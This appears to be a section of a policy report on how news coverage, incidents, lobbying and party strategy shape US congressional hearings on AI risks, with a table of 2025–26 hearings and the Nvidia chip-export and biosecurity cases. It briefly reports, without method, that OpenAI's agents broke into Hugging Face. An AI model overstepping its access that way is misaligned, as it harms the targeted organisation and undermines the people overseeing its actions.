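Stanford HAI counted 74 witnesses at hearings on national security from 2017 to 2025, compared with 113 at hearings on general AI governance. Both categories cover more than one risk. A witness on governance might discuss bias, extinction or both, and national security includes military uses of AI as well as threats from other countries.

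Hearing titles are more specific. *Hearings*, an online tracker that describes its coverage as partial, had 40 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. Seven qualified only because a subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, including one on the stone slab industry and one on the size of the Supreme Court. Another eight were sessions on particular bills, often several at once. The remaining 25 took place between May 2025 and April 2026, and the table sorts them by title.

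| Main subject | Hearings |
|---|---|
| Work, training and education | 6 |
| Competition with China and related security risks | 4 |
| General AI policy and strategy | 4 |
| Useful applications, such as in health care | 4 |
| Chatbots | 2 |
| Electricity and data centres | 2 |
| Biosecurity | 1 |
| Copyright | 1 |
| Finance | 1 |

None of the 25 hearing titles mentions extinction, loss of control over AI, discrimination or election deepfakes, although discrimination and misinformation were both common subjects in American news about AI harms. If other topics displaced discrimination from hearings in this period, China and workforce training are more likely to have done so than extinction, which had no hearing of its own on this list.

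Committees' topics overlapped with the news to some extent. Economic harm was among the most common subjects in coverage, and work is at the top of this table. But all six hearings on work and education belonged to one series, "Building an AI-Ready America", which the House Education and Workforce Committee and its subcommittees held between January and April 2026. One committee's plan therefore accounts for almost a quarter of the table. The hearing titles also emphasise preparing workers and employers to use AI, whereas news about jobs is often about people losing them. That emphasis suits a Republican majority that favoured innovation.

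A count of hearing titles can miss topics raised in testimony. Witnesses at a general hearing may have spent an hour on discrimination, for example. The tracker also omits at least one AI hearing from this period, the House Judiciary subcommittee's September 2025 session on state AI laws, and it ends before the Hugging Face breach. A similar list for the second half of 2026 would include at least the "Rogue AI" hearing, so the absence of loss of control from the earlier list is better evidence of what Congress did before a major incident than of its interests in general.

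### Jensen Huang and chip exports

On 3 December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee to discuss selling AI chips to China. The organisers had excluded Democrats, who called for him to testify in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Exactly a year later, he testified publicly before the same committee on much the same subject.

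By then Nvidia was in a scandal. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, had smuggled them to China. Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence, had also come to light. China has denied the allegation, and Huang testified that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Huang had resigned over the scandal, and Nvidia's board had rehired him at President Trump's urging.

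Congress was already working on chip exports before the scandal made them front-page news. The day after Huang's private meeting in 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reports that the bill would have barred the government, for at least 30 months, from licensing exports to China of any chips more powerful than those it already allowed. Some Republicans already distrusted Huang. Senator John Kennedy said he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on the subject. Four of the 25 hearings in the table above were about China, all held before December 2026.

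The scandal made it much harder for Republicans to treat Huang simply as a successful businessman with useful advice. In 2025 they met him behind closed doors, and Congress was planning to drop limits on chip sales from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying. In 2026 the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, questioned him under oath on camera and demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. Scott told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

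Senators also drew on press reports for their questions. Several cited a November 2025 Bloomberg interview in which Huang said there was "no diversion" of chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reported that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether he was the only chief executive who did not read front-page stories about his own business. Huang said that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

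Reporters had put Huang's earlier statements on the record, so senators at this hearing could compare them with his testimony. This effect of the press is separate from agenda setting, because the statements would have been useful even if chip exports had long been the committee's top priority.

It is harder to say how much of the change came from coverage and how much from the facts. A national security hearing is justified when the head of a strategically important company has an undisclosed relationship with someone connected to a customer under investigation, even if no newspaper mentions it. Warren said the main questions were about Nvidia's sales and the government's failure to stop them, not Huang's private life (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). However, senators may have learned of the relationship from the press,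 and a scandal about a famous person gives more members a reason to attend than a dispute over licensing rules does.

There is no sign that the hearing displaced one on another AI risk, and it may have helped the case for wider regulation. Warren, a senator who already wanted stronger rules, used a scandal about one company's exports to argue for regulating the industry. In an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, she argued that Huang's conduct showed why Congress should not rely on technology executives and had "an obligation to pass laws".

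### A biosecurity hearing without a scandal

On 17 December 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". Biosecurity here mainly means preventing people from using AI to help make biological weapons, and protecting the public if they try. The title does not refer to any company, executive or incident.

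This risk had also received little coverage compared with other AI harms. In the 27-country study of news up to October 2024, help with making weapons was only one part of the "content safety" category, which got far less coverage than societal risks such as job losses. Coverage may have grown by late 2025, but there was still no story like the Nvidia scandal to attract reporters.

The same subcommittee had held a hearing on chatbots four weeks earlier, when the deaths of teenagers who had used them were a major news story. It then took up a much more technical risk, which is weak evidence that heavily covered risks don't push out all others.

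A committee can learn about a risk from sources other than news coverage. AI developers had been testing for years whether their models could help with biological weapons, and had published some of the results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on biosecurity. A subcommittee that oversees public health agencies might well take up the subject after reading either. Senator Maggie Hassan's request for the GAO's audit of chatbots is a similar case.

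The Huang and biosecurity hearings suggest that a committee can hold a hearing on a risk without a scandal, but that a scandal can make the hearing much more prominent and bring in a witness who would otherwise stay away. Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially because the subjects differ in many ways besides coverage. For example, chip exports involve one dominant company and billions of dollars in sales, while no single company is responsible for biosecurity.

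### Other reasons a risk gets a hearing

The most obvious alternative explanation is that policymakers respond to the incidents themselves rather than to coverage of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a responsible legislator would want to know why even if few newspapers had reported it. Australia offers a partial test. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach himself, so news coverage can't have drawn his attention to it. Coverage may still have pressured OpenAI to send an executive to Sydney.

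Lobbying can keep a subject out of public view as well as promote it. Warren told Huang at the hearing that he had lobbied hard in 2025 to remove chip restrictions from the defence bill and had won another year without them. If she is right, the 2026 scandal may have mattered partly because it weakened that lobbying. Advocacy groups also try to create demand for hearings. The week Huang testified, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing more than $1 million to halt frontier AI development, according to WPXI. A rise in coverage could reflect such campaigns rather than independent decisions by editors.

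Party strategy explains the choice of some hearing topics better than press coverage does. Republicans could use the Huang hearing to appear tough on China, and Democrats could use it to attack the Trump administration, which Warren accused of failing to enforce export controls. Both parties therefore wanted the hearing. A hearing on discrimination in hiring software has no comparable appeal for a Republican chair, who might not schedule one even if the press covered the issue heavily.

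Legislators also create the news that later seems to influence them. Two days before the Senate hearing, leaders of two House committees questioned Huang in private. KIOS reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of one of the committees, then told reporters that Huang had shown "willful blindness". Nvidia's general counsel testified privately the next day, and lawmakers spoke to the press again. By the time the public hearing began, much of that week's coverage was about what legislators had said. Counting the stories published before the hearing would therefore make it look as if the press had led legislators.

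In the cases detailed enough to judge, coverage seems to have affected when and how publicly committees took up a risk more than which risks they chose. Chip exports were already a priority, and members of Congress had been discussing AI safety for years before the Hugging Face breach. But these cases are unusually famous. If coverage matters most because risks without it never get a hearing, studying hearings would miss that effect.

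### What data would separate the causes

The date of a hearing is a poor measure of when a committee chose its subject. Staff emails, draft witness lists and dated invitations would show when the chair decided. Researchers could compare those dates with a weekly count of news stories about each risk, and with records of when each incident happened and when officials learned of it.

| Possible cause | Data needed | Pattern that would support it |
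|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Weekly stories on each risk; the date the chair chose the subject | Coverage rises first, and similar incidents with less coverage get fewer hearings |
| Real incidents | When each incident happened, how serious it was, and when officials heard | Committees take up serious incidents even when few outlets report them |
| Lobbying | Dated records of meetings, and which bill or risk they concerned | Subjects appear or disappear after meetings, while coverage stays the same |
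| Party strategy | Hearing subjects under chairs from each party | Subjects change with control of the committee, while coverage stays the same |
| Legislators making news | Dates and times of letters, press releases and interviews | Coverage rises after members speak, not before |

Researchers would also need complete committee calendars, including hearings unrelated to AI, to tell whether a new hearing on rogue agents replaced one on discrimination, one on broadband, or nothing.

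Comparing incidents that became public on busy and quiet news days would come closer to an experiment. If two AI failures are equally serious but one comes out during a hurricane, it will probably get less coverage for reasons unrelated to AI. If it also led to fewer letters and hearings, that would be good evidence that coverage influences policymakers. But few failures are comparable, and companies may deliberately release bad news when reporters are busy.

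Researchers could also repeat the experiment by King, Schneer and White with articles about different AI risks. An effect would be easier to detect in legislators' letters, floor speeches and posts than in hearings, which are too rare to be a good outcome measure. The tracker lists only 25 hearings with a clear AI subject in about a year, and a week of articles from small outlets would be unlikely to cause one.

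The change of party control in January 2027 will provide some evidence without an experiment. Democrats will take over every committee within days, while news coverage of most AI risks is unlikely to change as abruptly. If hearings on discrimination or workers' rights then increase but coverage of those subjects does not, the chairs' preferences will explain the increase better than press coverage will.
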